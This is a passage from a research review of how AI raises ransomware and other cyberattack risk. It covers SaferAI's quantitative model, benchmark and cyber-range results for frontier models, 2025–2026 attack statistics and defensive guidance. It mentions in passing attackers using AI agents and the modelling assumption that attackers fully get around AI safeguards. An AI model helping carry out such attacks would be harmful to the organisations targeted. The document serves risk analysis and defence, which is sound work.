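In each scenario, the expected damage per year is the number of actors × attempts per actor × the probability of success × the damage per success. Murray and colleagues first estimated these factors for a world without useful AI. For ransomware against companies of 75 to 250 employees, they assumed 10 criminal groups making 200 attempts each, a 6.4 percent chance of success, and about $0.8 million in damage per success, mostly recovery costs. Multiplying these gives about $102 million a year.

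Murray and colleagues identified the ATT&CK tactics that the attack requires, estimated the chance of succeeding at each given success at the one before, and multiplied these chances to get the attack's probability of success. They later estimated the same chances for attackers with AI that solves every benchmark task in the model.

| Tactic | Most likely value without AI | Most likely value with AI |
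|---|---|---|
| Initial Access (getting in) | 60% | 77% |
| Execution (running harmful code) | 50% | 60% |
| Privilege Escalation (gaining wider rights) | 70% | 82% |
| Discovery (exploring the network) | 85% | 81% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% | 71% |
| Collection | 90% | 90% |
| Command and Control | 90% | 93% |
| Exfiltration (copying data out) | 85% | 91% |
| Impact (encrypting files) | 80% | 84% |
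| All nine multiplied | 6.4% | 14% |

SaferAI's model treats Reconnaissance and Resource Development, which includes preparing tools, as certain to succeed. Google's specialists had judged preparing tools to be the most costly stage of an attack. Help with this stage can therefore affect the model's estimate only indirectly, through more actors, more attempts or a higher chance of success at later stages.

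The inputs are rough, particularly the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues calculated 150 attempts a year from the working time of a ten-person group, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the number of ransoms a group would need to keep going. They settled on 200, with 500 at the top of their range. But for the second and third estimates, they assumed that about 10 percent of attempts succeed. With the 6.4 percent they eventually used, those estimates become about 550 and 625, both above their range.

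An "attempt" here means trying to break into one particular vulnerable system. Murray and colleagues also looked at another source, which listed 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or about 500 a day for each person they thought was involved in ransomware. That figure probably includes every phishing email or scan.

### From a benchmark score to a simulated year

Murray and colleagues tied each factor that AI might change to one of two benchmarks. In the ransomware scenario, BountyBench, which uses real software flaws, informs the estimates for the number of actors, the number of attempts and the first three tactics in the table. Cybench, the set of competition puzzles, informs those for lateral movement, encryption and damage. Some of these links are weak. For example, Murray and colleagues used Cybench's cryptography puzzles as a proxy for skill at ransom negotiation, while acknowledging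 that neither benchmark suited it.

Experts then look at a benchmark task, imagine criminals with an AI model that can solve that task and all easier ones, and estimate a factor such as the number of groups that would attack. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. Nine security experts did this for ransomware attacks on small companies, discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, because there were ten factors with five tasks for each.

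To place a real AI system on this scale, researchers have to reduce its score to the single hardest task it can do, which loses a lot of information. The best BountyBench agent of 2025 found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. Murray and colleagues treated it as able to do the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, because its five ranks add up to 113, while the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including the 15th would exceed 113. The agent had done only two of those 14 tasks, plus three much harder ones.

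The last step is a simulation in which a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies the values. The computer repeats this many thousands of times to produce a spread of possible annual damage. For ransomware against small companies with the AI of late 2025, the most likely total was about $103 million, but one simulated year in 20 exceeded $1.7 billion.

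Murray and colleagues ran the simulation for two levels of AI, the best of late 2025 and a "saturated" level at which AI solves all the tasks. By April 2026, AI had reached the saturated level on Cybench, where Claude Mythos Preview solved every task Anthropic gave it. Further improvement in the skills Cybench measures won't change the estimates unless somebody adds harder tests.

### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

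Murray and colleagues distinguish three ways in which AI can help attackers. *Efficacy uplift* is the probability that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the probability without it. *Volume uplift* compares the total number of attacks:

volume uplift = (attempts per actor with AI × actors with AI) / (attempts per actor without AI × actors without AI)

*Target uplift* means that attackers can take on larger or better-defended victims than before. It has no formula, so Murray and colleagues looked for it by comparing the scenarios for small and large victims.

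Suppose that 20 groups each make 100 attempts a year without AI, and that AI brings in 10 more groups and raises everyone's attempts to 120. Total attempts rise from 2,000 to 3,600, a volume uplift of 1.8. If the chance of success also rises from 5 to 8 percent, an efficacy uplift of 1.6, successful attacks nearly triple, from 100 to 288, even though the number of groups, the attempts per group and the chance of success each rose by 60 percent or less.

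Volume uplift covers more than throughput uplift. In this example, the existing groups do 1.2 times as much as before, which is throughput uplift. The rest of the increase comes from newcomers, and if they could not have attacked without AI, that part is capability uplift. Defenders could not tell from the single figure of 1.8 whether existing groups were doing more or new ones had started attacking.

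### What the model found

With the AI of late 2025, expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven scenarios. The largest relative increase was in amateur phishing, where the estimates were based on AI already being able to research victims and write emails tailored to them. Modeled damage rose significantly further at the saturated level. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether weak or strong attackers gained more.

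Expected damage fell in state espionage and in ransomware against large companies. One reason was that the language model making the estimates thought the AI of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other was that giving a narrower range can lower the average. For quantities such as damage, the method adds the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then divides by six. Suppose the baseline for an attack is a low of $50,000, a most likely value of $100,000 and a high of $750,000, which gives an average of $200,000. An estimator who thinks AI makes the attack worse, but gives a narrower range of $80,000, $120,000 and $160,000, lowers the average to $120,000. The language model often narrowed the ranges in this way, so the two decreases are poor evidence that AI hinders attackers.

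The number of attempts per actor was not the largest driver of change in any scenario. Murray and colleagues compared drivers using the logarithm of each factor's increase, so that the contributions add up. In the invented example, the better chance of success accounts for 44 percent of the change, the new groups for 38 percent and the extra attempts for 17 percent. According to the language model's explanations, more attempts would increase the risk of arrest and require more infrastructure. Studies of cybercrime describe similar limits, but the language model may have learned them from such studies, so its agreement adds little evidence.

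The evidence on how AI's effect varies by target was mixed. AI increased the number of groups attacking small companies but barely increased the number attacking large ones. For infrastructure, the number of attackers rose more for large power companies than for small ones, while successful attacks rose less.

Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and warn against reading them as forecasts. They also assume that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards completely and that defenders do nothing new in response, both of which raise the estimates.

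### A language model in place of experts

Nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, more than the researchers could ask of volunteers. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part, so they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for most of the estimates, prompting it to answer as five different security experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes profiles that differ in approach, such as an expert who focuses on practical obstacles and real-world success rates. One human expert checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

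In the scenario that both the humans and the language model assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, estimates 70 percent lower for both attackers and attempts would make the total 11 times lower, even if all the other estimates matched. The humans' estimates of the increase in total damage were much larger than the model's, in places by more than a factor of ten.

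The human estimates may also have been wrong. A minority of very high values pulled their average above the middle half of the simulated outcomes. One expert gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty. The two sets of estimates show that the model's conclusions about volume depend heavily on who supplies the numbers.

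Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested language models as experts more thoroughly. Fritz had also worked on SaferAI's model, so the study is not fully independent. Panels of simulated experts predicted how well AI agents had scored on three hacking benchmarks, given the results of other agents. The two strongest models' predictions were off by only about 4.5 to 6 percentage points. But across the benchmarks, the true result fell within the simulated experts' plausible ranges only 39 to 80 percent of the time, so the ranges were too narrow.

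Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with other language models. They traced one systematic disagreement with the humans to a question that was unclear about what the experts should assume. After they reworded it, the panels gave consistent answers. The largest remaining disagreements in their comparisons were about open-ended counts and distant forecasts. Benchmark results are a good check on estimates of technical success, but they can't be used to test whether people or language models can predict how many criminals will take up ransomware.

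### Why one method gives 0.084 and another 0.60

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses SaferAI's approach to compare the danger levels at which AI companies promise stronger safeguards. The comparison requires the probability that a skilled criminal group completes an attack on a company network. Multiplying SaferAI's probabilities for each stage of the attack gives 0.084. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished AISI's cyber range The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, which gives 0.60. The paper describes these as two estimates of the same quantity and leaves the sevenfold gap as an open question.

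The two numbers measure different things. The 0.084 comes from SaferAI's values for attacks without AI. It is higher than SaferAI's own 0.064 because it leaves out two steps, Discovery and Command and Control. On the range, the attacker starts with a way in and has to take control of the network, but doesn't have to encrypt any files. SaferAI's published values allow a rough correction for these differences.

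| Calculation | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| Stage probabilities without AI, as Anterola and colleagues multiplied them | 0.084 |
| The same stages with AI that solves every benchmark task | 0.19 |
| Leaving out Initial Access as well | 0.24 |
| Leaving out encryption as well | 0.29 |
| The Last Ones, 6 of 10 runs | 0.60 |

The remaining gap is about twofold and could be due to chance, since 6 successes in 10 runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 26 percent. The earlier version of Mythos Preview finished 3 runs in 10, almost exactly the corrected figure, but this match is weak evidence for the correction. The correction assumes that Mythos Preview could solve every BountyBench task, which its Cybench results make plausible but don't establish. The range also had no active defenders, so attacks on it should succeed more often than attacks on the companies SaferAI's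 values describe, which have at least antivirus software and some security staff.

Multiplying the success rates of each stage can also give the wrong total when victims differ. For example, suppose a seven-stage attack targets two equally common kinds of company. Each stage succeeds 90 percent of the time at weak companies and 40 percent at strong ones. The average at each stage is 65 percent, which gives an estimate of 5 percent for all seven stages. But 48 percent of attacks on weak companies succeed and almost none on strong ones, so the overall rate is 24 percent. An expert who pictures an average company at every stage will therefore put the total far too low. Experts can avoid this error by remembering that an intruder who has passed three stages is probably inside a weak company.

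The choice of starting point matters even more for uplift. If the chance of success is 0.084 without AI and 0.60 with it, efficacy uplift is about 7. But in their own damage calculation, Anterola and colleagues set the chance without AI at 0.50 for ransomware against large companies, which makes the uplift only 1.2. They chose 0.50 so that the damage from all their attack types would add up to a global estimate of $500 billion a year for cybercrime. Both starting points are guesses, because nobody has measured how often such attacks fail.

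Anterola and colleagues used the 0.60 in their main estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of damage a year. Using 0.084 instead would lower the estimate only to about $52 billion, because nearly three-quarters of the $68 billion comes from phishing and other simple attacks that the range doesn't test. Their assumption about who uses AI has a larger effect. They count only the damage from extra attacks, but if existing ransomware groups also raised their success rate from 0.50 to 0.60, ransomware against large companies would add $32 billion of damage instead of $12 billion.

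Results on ranges have since become even harder to use as probabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which, read as a probability, would mean that every such attack on a real company works. For a realistic figure, researchers would also need to know how often defenders notice an intruder and stop the attack.

### Other approaches in 2026

Some AI companies set limits on uplift directly instead of estimating damage. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists several. The AI company Magic set its limit at a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks. In 2023 OpenAI proposed a limit at which operators save more than half their time on key tasks, but later dropped it for unknown reasons. Such limits are easier to test than a dollar figure because testers don't have to estimate the number of criminals or the losses of victims. The limits also vary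 widely in strictness. By Amdahl's law, AI must remove 90 percent of the cost of a whole attack to cut it tenfold, but only 50 percent to halve it.

*Toward Risk Thresholds* also uses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. SaferAI's model is a simple Bayesian network. A more detailed network could represent several routes through an attack and update its estimates as new test results or incidents came in. But every added link requires another probability, and experts already struggled to make 50 estimates each.

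Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, after a workshop with 22 experts. Several coauthors, including Murray, work at SaferAI. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear engineers, whose methods inspired this work, can usually list in advance how a reactor may fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but the researchers found no agreement on what that is.

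## Have attacks become faster or more numerous?

If AI saves attackers as much work as the tests suggest, the effect should eventually appear in data on real attacks. By most measures, criminals moved faster and claimed more victims in 2025 than in 2024. None of these measures shows how much of the change came from AI, and two widely repeated figures that seem to show this measure something else. Many of the annual figures published in 2026 describe 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview and the stronger models that followed it. Nearly all the figures come from companies that sell security products and benefit when customers see a growing threat.

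### How many attacks there are

Nobody can count all cyberattacks, because many victims don't report them and many failed attempts go unnoticed. Ransomware attacks are easier to count than most, since the groups behind them run "leak sites" where they name victims and publish stolen data.

The security firm KELA recorded 7,549 ransomware victims in 2025, according to Digital IT News' *KELA Report Shows Surge in Cybercrime Driven by AI Threats* (2026). That is 45 percent more than in 2024, which implies about 5,200 victims that year. BlackFog (2026), which sells protection against data theft, counted 1,174 publicly disclosed attacks, up 49 percent from about 790, and tracked undisclosed attacks separately. The crime index in CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) shows a 35 percent rise in leaks by ransomware groups. *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026), written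 for the security firm Emsisoft, reports that the growth continued into 2026, with new highs in the third quarter.

Other data show declines in ransomware. Apostol (2026), in *Kaspersky 2026 Ransomware Report Details Shifting Threats*, reports that Kaspersky found the share of organisations affected by ransomware fell in every region in 2025. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2025), based on a survey in ten countries, found modest decreases in how often attackers struck and how often they succeeded.

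Both sets of figures could be right, because groups mostly use leak sites to expose victims who refuse to pay. In the latest edition of the survey, Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), 59 percent of victims had paid, compared with 69 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in 2024. The share who refused rose from 22 percent in the 2024 survey to 31 percent in the 2025 survey. If attacks had stayed at the same number and groups had named everyone who refused, leak sites would have listed 41 percent more victims. The real effect was probably smaller, since groups don't name every victim who refuses and sometimes name one who later pays. Still, a falling payment rate could explain a good part of the rise in named victims without any increase in attacks.

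### How many victims each group has

The number of victims per group comes closer to measuring throughput uplift, because it shows whether the same criminals are doing more. CrowdStrike's most active ransomware group of 2025, PUNK SPIDER, carried out 198 observed intrusions, up 134 percent from about 85. The group also used AI-written scripts during attacks. But any year's busiest group has probably grown faster than the rest, so its growth doesn't represent ransomware groups in general.

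New groups account for some of the extra victims. The incident-response firm S-RM handled more than 800 incidents in 2025 and encountered 67 ransomware groups, up from 58 the year before, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). If the total number of groups also grew by 16 percent while victims grew by the 45 percent KELA reported, victims per group rose by about 25 percent. This estimate is rough because it combines two companies' data and because S-RM would encounter more groups by taking on more cases.

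The number of people in a group also varies. Many ransomware groups rent their software to outside partners, so a group can double its victims by recruiting more partners. Victims per person would be a better measure, but outsiders seldom know how many people are involved.

### Time from break-in to spread

CrowdStrike (2026), in a summary of its report, defines breakout time as the time between an intruder's first access and the move to another system. The company publishes an average for the criminal intrusions it observes.

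| Year | Average breakout time | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes | – |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | −14% |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | −26% |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | −23% |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | −40% |

CrowdStrike describes the latest change in breakout time as a 65 percent increase in speed, which means the time fell by about 40 percent. The fastest breakout of 2025 took 27 seconds.

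Breakout time was falling before criminals had useful language models. It fell by about 21 percent a year from 2021 to 2024. At that pace it would have reached 38 minutes in 2025, so the earlier trend accounts for about 10 minutes of that year's 19-minute drop. AI may explain some of the other 9 minutes, but so may changes in how intruders get in. In 2025, 82 percent of CrowdStrike's detections involved no malware, compared with 51 percent in 2020, because more intruders now log in with real accounts and use the victim's own tools. In one case, a group persuaded a law firm employee to grant remote access and was trying to copy files out within four minutes. CrowdStrike's account of the case mentions a trusted support program but not AI.

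A change in the mix of attackers can also lower the average breakout time. Suppose groups that phone employees always take 10 minutes to break out and all other groups take 60. If the phone groups' share of intrusions rises from 24 to 62 percent, the average falls from 48 to 29 minutes, even though no group has become faster.

### Time from disclosure to exploitation

Another measure is how soon attackers first exploit a software flaw after it becomes public. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), based on the company's investigations and data from more than 625,000 customers, gives two recent examples. Attackers exploited a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a security product, within 24 hours of the publication of code showing how to do so. They exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models, within 36 hours of its disclosure.

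In June 2026 the American government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, cut its deadline for repairing the most dangerous flaws to three days and named AI as one reason. This is an official judgement that defenders have less time, not a measurement. Two quick cases can't establish a typical time either, particularly as Sophos timed each from a different starting event.

Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before anyone has disclosed it. CrowdStrike observed 42 percent more of these "zero-days" in 2025 than in 2024. The company's press release, CrowdStrike (2026), misreports this increase as a share, with the claim that "42% of vulnerabilities were exploited before public disclosure".

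Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* has the largest sample, with more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. *2026 Verizon DBIR* (Underhill, 2026) reports that attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31 percent of breaches, and that this method has overtaken the misuse of login details, at 13 percent. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) shows the opposite trend, with the share of attacks caused by exploited flaws falling from 32 to 18 percent. The trend therefore depends on which victims are counted. Verizon's data cover breaches of all kinds, whereas Sophos surveyed 2,158 ransomware victims in 17 countries between January and March 2026.

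Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time organisations took to repair a flaw grew by 11 days. Attackers working at the same speed would therefore have found more systems still vulnerable, so Verizon's figure doesn't show that attackers became faster.

Defenders' use of AI to search for flaws also affects this measure. In two months, an AI system built by Unit 42 confirmed 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects, 99.4 percent of them previously unreported, according to THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026). When developers publish such flaws along with fixes, attackers learn of more weaknesses without searching for them.

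The 31 percent figure covers every breach that began with an exploited flaw, whether or not the attackers used AI. Verizon's findings on AI came from a different source, the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied at Anthropic. Some publishers wrongly attributed the entire 31 percent to attackers' use of AI. The headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) states that AI helped hackers exploit flaws in 31 percent of recent breaches, and ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) makes the same mistake.

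### "AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks"

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) reported on the latest survey from Semperis, which sells protection for the systems that manage user accounts. All 1,200 IT and security professionals surveyed worked at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families*. The 84% is therefore a share of victims, not attacks. CBS's opening sentence describes the figure correctly, but its headline and Semperis's own summary, which refers to "84% of attacks", do not.

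The share of victims hit by an attack involving AI can be higher than the share of attacks that involved AI, because 69 percent of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. Suppose that, of 100 victims, 31 had one attack and 69 had two, making 169 attacks. If 84 of the victims had exactly one attack involving AI, and the rest had none, then AI was involved in attacks on 84 percent of victims but in only about 50 percent of attacks.

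Semperis counted any attack that "weaponized AI in some way". It also reports that 40 percent of respondents had suffered an "AI-based" attack and that 44 percent said attackers had exploited their company's AI agents or systems. If Semperis obtained its 84 percent figure by adding these two shares, more than half of it concerns attacks on companies' AI tools, which a person can carry out without using AI.

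Victims can also rarely tell whether an attacker used AI. Sophos could document one attacker's use of about a dozen AI agents only because the attacker had left the development tools on a device Sophos could examine. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* reports that in November 2026 Bitdefender described a ransomware attack run partly by a person and partly by AI as the first of its kind the company had investigated. If 84 percent of attacks looked like this one, a company that investigates intrusions would very likely have seen one before.

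In the survey for Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), 65 percent of ransomware victims "confirmed" that AI had made the attack more effective, but none of them could have seen how the same attack would have gone without AI.

The true share of attacks with some AI involvement could also be higher than 84 percent. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" (Woollacott, 2026, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). Counting any use of AI would then put the share close to 100 percent, but that figure would not distinguish a criminal who had a chatbot translate one email from one whose agents ran the whole break-in. The 84 percent figure also doesn't show a trend, because Semperis's summary compares ransom payments with earlier years but gives no earlier figure for AI.

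### "AI-enabled cyber-attacks nearly doubled"

In February 2026, CrowdStrike reported an 89 percent increase in "attacks by AI-enabled adversaries" between 2024 and 2025. The subtitle of its press release shortened this to "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%". The same day, Palmer (2026) wrote in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* that the number of AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled.

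As CrowdStrike originally worded it, the percentage covers every attack by an "AI-enabled adversary", whether or not that attack used AI. If a group uses AI in 5 of its 100 attacks, all 100 count. Neither the press release nor the company's summary gives the number of attacks behind the percentage or the number of groups that qualified. The report charts incidents for four groups as examples. Incidents involving PUNK SPIDER and a North Korean group that places fake IT workers in companies more than doubled, while those involving the other two groups rose by 16 and 88 percent.

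CrowdStrike's way of identifying groups that use AI could exaggerate the growth in their attacks, because investigators have more chances to find traces of AI in a group that attacks often. Suppose that 100 groups each made 10 attacks in 2024. In 2025, half of them made 20 and half made 5, so the total rose by 25 percent. All the groups used AI equally, but investigators found proof of it in only 2 percent of attacks. They would then have identified about 17 of the busier groups and 5 of the quieter ones as users of AI. Those 22 groups made 220 attacks in 2024 and 365 in 2025, an increase of 66 percent, even though AI caused none of it.

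AI may still have caused part of the 89 percent increase, which is well above the 38 percent rise in intrusions linked to China and the 35 percent rise in leaks by ransomware groups. CrowdStrike also found that most groups that had adopted AI increased their attacks. But it did not publish the growth among groups without AI, which is needed to tell how much of the increase AI caused.

### Two readings of the same figures

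Some researchers think AI is already making attacks faster and more numerous. Google's analysts described attackers whose AI agents broke into a cloud system, then planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours. Sophos saw agents reduce weeks of malware testing to days. Microsoft also concludes in its October 2026 annual report that AI is speeding up attacks and making advanced techniques easier (reported in Geller, 2026, *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says*). The trend in breakout time fits this view, as does the 141 percent rise in spam that CrowdStrike found for 2025. If AI use often leaves no trace, investigators will underestimate its role.

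Others think that AI mostly speeds up familiar attacks, and that the number of attacks depends on other things. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), from an American think tank that doesn't sell security products, argues that AI has changed the speed and cost of attacks but not their basic methods. CrowdStrike largely agrees, and it found no sign that attackers had adopted AI agents at scale in 2025. It attributes part of that year's growth in crime to rising cryptocurrency prices, including a 55 percent gain in Bitcoin, which made extortion more profitable. Attackers also found a better trick that doesn't require AI, a fake "prove you are human" test that persuades people to install malware. Incidents using it rose by 563 percent.

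Connolly is more sceptical, suggesting that AI may not yet be very effective in real attacks because Iran and Russia attacked data centres with physical weapons in 2026, although a cyberattack would have been more precise and probably cheaper. This is weak evidence, since a destroyed data centre stays out of action longer than a hacked one, and a state's choice of weapon in a war is a poor guide to how much AI helps a ransomware group.

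The fact that attacks look familiar is also weak evidence about their number, because a criminal can use AI to send the same kind of phishing email to ten times as many people. CSIS cites a Microsoft finding that people are 4.5 times as likely to click on phishing emails when AI writes them. Heiding and colleagues found exactly the same ratio between AI emails and ordinary scams in their small experiment, so the figure may come from that study and not from attacks Microsoft observed.

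Current evidence that AI has made attacks faster is stronger than the evidence that it has made them more numerous. Investigators have seen AI shorten particular tasks, and breakout time fell faster than its earlier trend. The number of victims has also grown, but that growth has several other plausible causes, and no published count separates their effects from AI's.

### Which data would separate the two readings

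The most useful comparison would follow the same groups before and after they adopted AI, alongside similar groups that did not. Suppose attacks by adopters rose from 100 to 189, an increase of 89 percent, while attacks by the others rose from 100 to 140. The adopters would then have made 35 percent more attacks than expected (189/140). Researchers would have to choose the groups by their activity before adoption, so that they didn't count a group as an AI user because it had a busy year.

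Investigators would need to record, for each stage of an incident, whether they found signs of AI, found good evidence of a person at work, or could not tell, because a single yes or no for the whole attack would not distinguish a translated email from an automated break-in. Reporting breakout times separately for each method of entry would show whether intruders are getting faster or merely choosing quicker ways in. The median time to first exploitation across all exploited software flaws would be more informative than the fastest cases, especially if researchers also knew how many systems remained unpatched.

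To measure volume, governments could require victims to report attacks, including victims who paid, which would remove the bias in counts from leak sites. Researchers could also check whether phishing or break-ins fall whenever a popular model goes offline or a provider bans many accounts, and recover afterwards. That pattern would be much better evidence of AI's effect than a comparison of two annual totals. The absence of a fall would not prove that AI made no difference, because attackers might have switched quickly to another model.

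## What should defenders plan for?

Organisations have to plan their security before anyone can measure how far AI has raised the number of attacks. They can start by planning for more frequent and faster attacks, since partial automation makes both easier. The main British advice is the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December, the same day as AISI's results for Zero Energy.

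According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. It says it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks. It is most worried about networks that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security, or the Cyber Assessment Framework, a stricter standard used for essential services. The NCSC warns against concluding that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It acknowledges that its advice is not new, but wants organisations to act on it much faster now.

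### More attempts make basic security more valuable

Suppose a company faces 10 serious attempts a year, each with a 2 percent chance of success. The chance of at least one break-in is 18 percent. If automation raises the number of attempts to 50, the chance rises to 64 percent. To get back to 18 percent, the company has to cut each attempt's chance of success to 0.4 percent. That improvement would prevent about one break-in every six years at 10 attempts a year and four every five years at 50, so the same precautions are worth five times as much.

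The calculation treats the attempts as independent, but attackers with similar tools often try the same weakness. A company that removes that weakness stops many attempts at once.

British organisations may already be seeing this kind of increase. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software designed for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave them no ability that typical attackers lacked, so this is throughput uplift, and familiar precautions still work against it. The rise does not necessarily mean more attacks overall, since some attackers may only have changed their methods.

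The NCSC's first priority is the "internet-connected edge", the systems outsiders can reach. It tells organisations to remove internet access from anything that does not need it and to put many of the remaining systems behind a login service or a company VPN. It also recommends passkeys, which replace passwords with a key stored on the user's device. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* lists administrators' login pages, old systems and equipment that controls physical processes as the systems most in need of shielding.

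### Less time to repair flaws

Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw within a day or two of its disclosure, so a monthly repair schedule is too slow. In June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires US federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and lets them put off low-risk ones (CISA, 2026). For the most serious flaws, civilian agencies have three calendar days to fix the system, disable it or take it off the internet (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). CISA had previously allowed 14 to 21 days in most cases for flaws that attackers were already exploiting (陳, 2026, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*).

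Agencies now have 3 days, 14 days, 60 days or until the next upgrade to fix a flaw. The deadline depends on whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether success gives them partial or full control. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing system, the three-day limit applies when they can automate the attack or gain full control. As AI automates more attacks, more flaws that give only partial control will probably fall under the three-day limit.

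In October, CISA set a similarly short deadline for federal agencies to address flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that agencies had two days left, although nobody yet knew how many attacks had succeeded (*CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

Even three days can be too long. In the two recent cases that Sophos timed, an agency that took three days to fix the flaw, counting from the same starting points as Sophos, would have stayed vulnerable for at least 36 to 48 hours after the first attacks. The NCSC wants organisations to repair internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)".

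| Who | What they should do | By when | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American civilian agencies | Deal with the most dangerous flaws | Three calendar days | Yes |
| American civilian agencies | Adopt all of CISA's new rules | 7 December 2026 | Yes |
| Cloud services approved for American government use | Adopt matching rules | 7 December 2026 | Yes |
| British organisations | Repair internet-facing systems | Within hours of a fix | No |
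| British organisations | Prepare for open models as capable as the best of late 2026 | During 2027 | No |

The third row comes from FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves those cloud services. CISA's acting director "strongly encourages" everyone else to adopt similar rules, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The last row is based on AISI's finding that open models trail the best restricted ones by about four to six months. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so if that gap held, an equally capable open model would arrive between March and May 2027.

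Many organisations can't install every fix that quickly. In May the NCSC advised them to update internet-facing systems first and critical security systems next, according to Computer Weekly. The NCSC also told them to plan for larger and more frequent updates, including at their suppliers.

### Containing an intruder before a person can respond

CrowdStrike found that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first computer they entered to another. If an alert waits 20 minutes for an analyst who needs another 15 to decide what to do, an average intruder has already spread. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. Their advice was to "focus on fast containment and recovery", as quoted in techpartner.news' *Five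 Eyes security alliance issues warning on AI risks*.

Containment at that speed has to be partly automatic. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists automated response among the main ways defenders can use AI. But Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, warned in September that autonomous defence was not ready to rely on. A hasty repair or a badly chosen firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Chismon argued that a person therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

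Organisations can reconcile the two pieces of advice by automating only actions that do little harm when the alarm is false. The criteria in Chismon's own framework are an automatic action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Suppose the building supplier's security software can disconnect the accounts computer from the network, which would cost $100 in lost work and stop an attack costing $500,000. Disconnecting it pays for itself if at least one alert in 5,000 is real. Shutting down the whole company for a day might cost $200,000, so at least 40 percent of alerts would have to be real to justify the expense. The supplier can let the software disconnect one computer and leave the decision to shut down the company to a manager.

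### Watching for what AI does badly

Getting into a network is only part of an attack. Current models are much better at exploiting flaws than at staying hidden, as Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed. Agents also attack the wrong systems and rely on passwords that do not work. These mistakes leave traces, such as repeated failed logins or one computer suddenly contacting many others.

Defenders may therefore benefit most from monitoring what happens after a break-in. New Zealand's guidance tells organisations to assume that an attacker will get in and to monitor their networks and individual machines for suspicious behaviour. The NCSC expects that defenders could detect most attacks of the kind AISI tested, but detection helps only if a person or an automated system responds in time.

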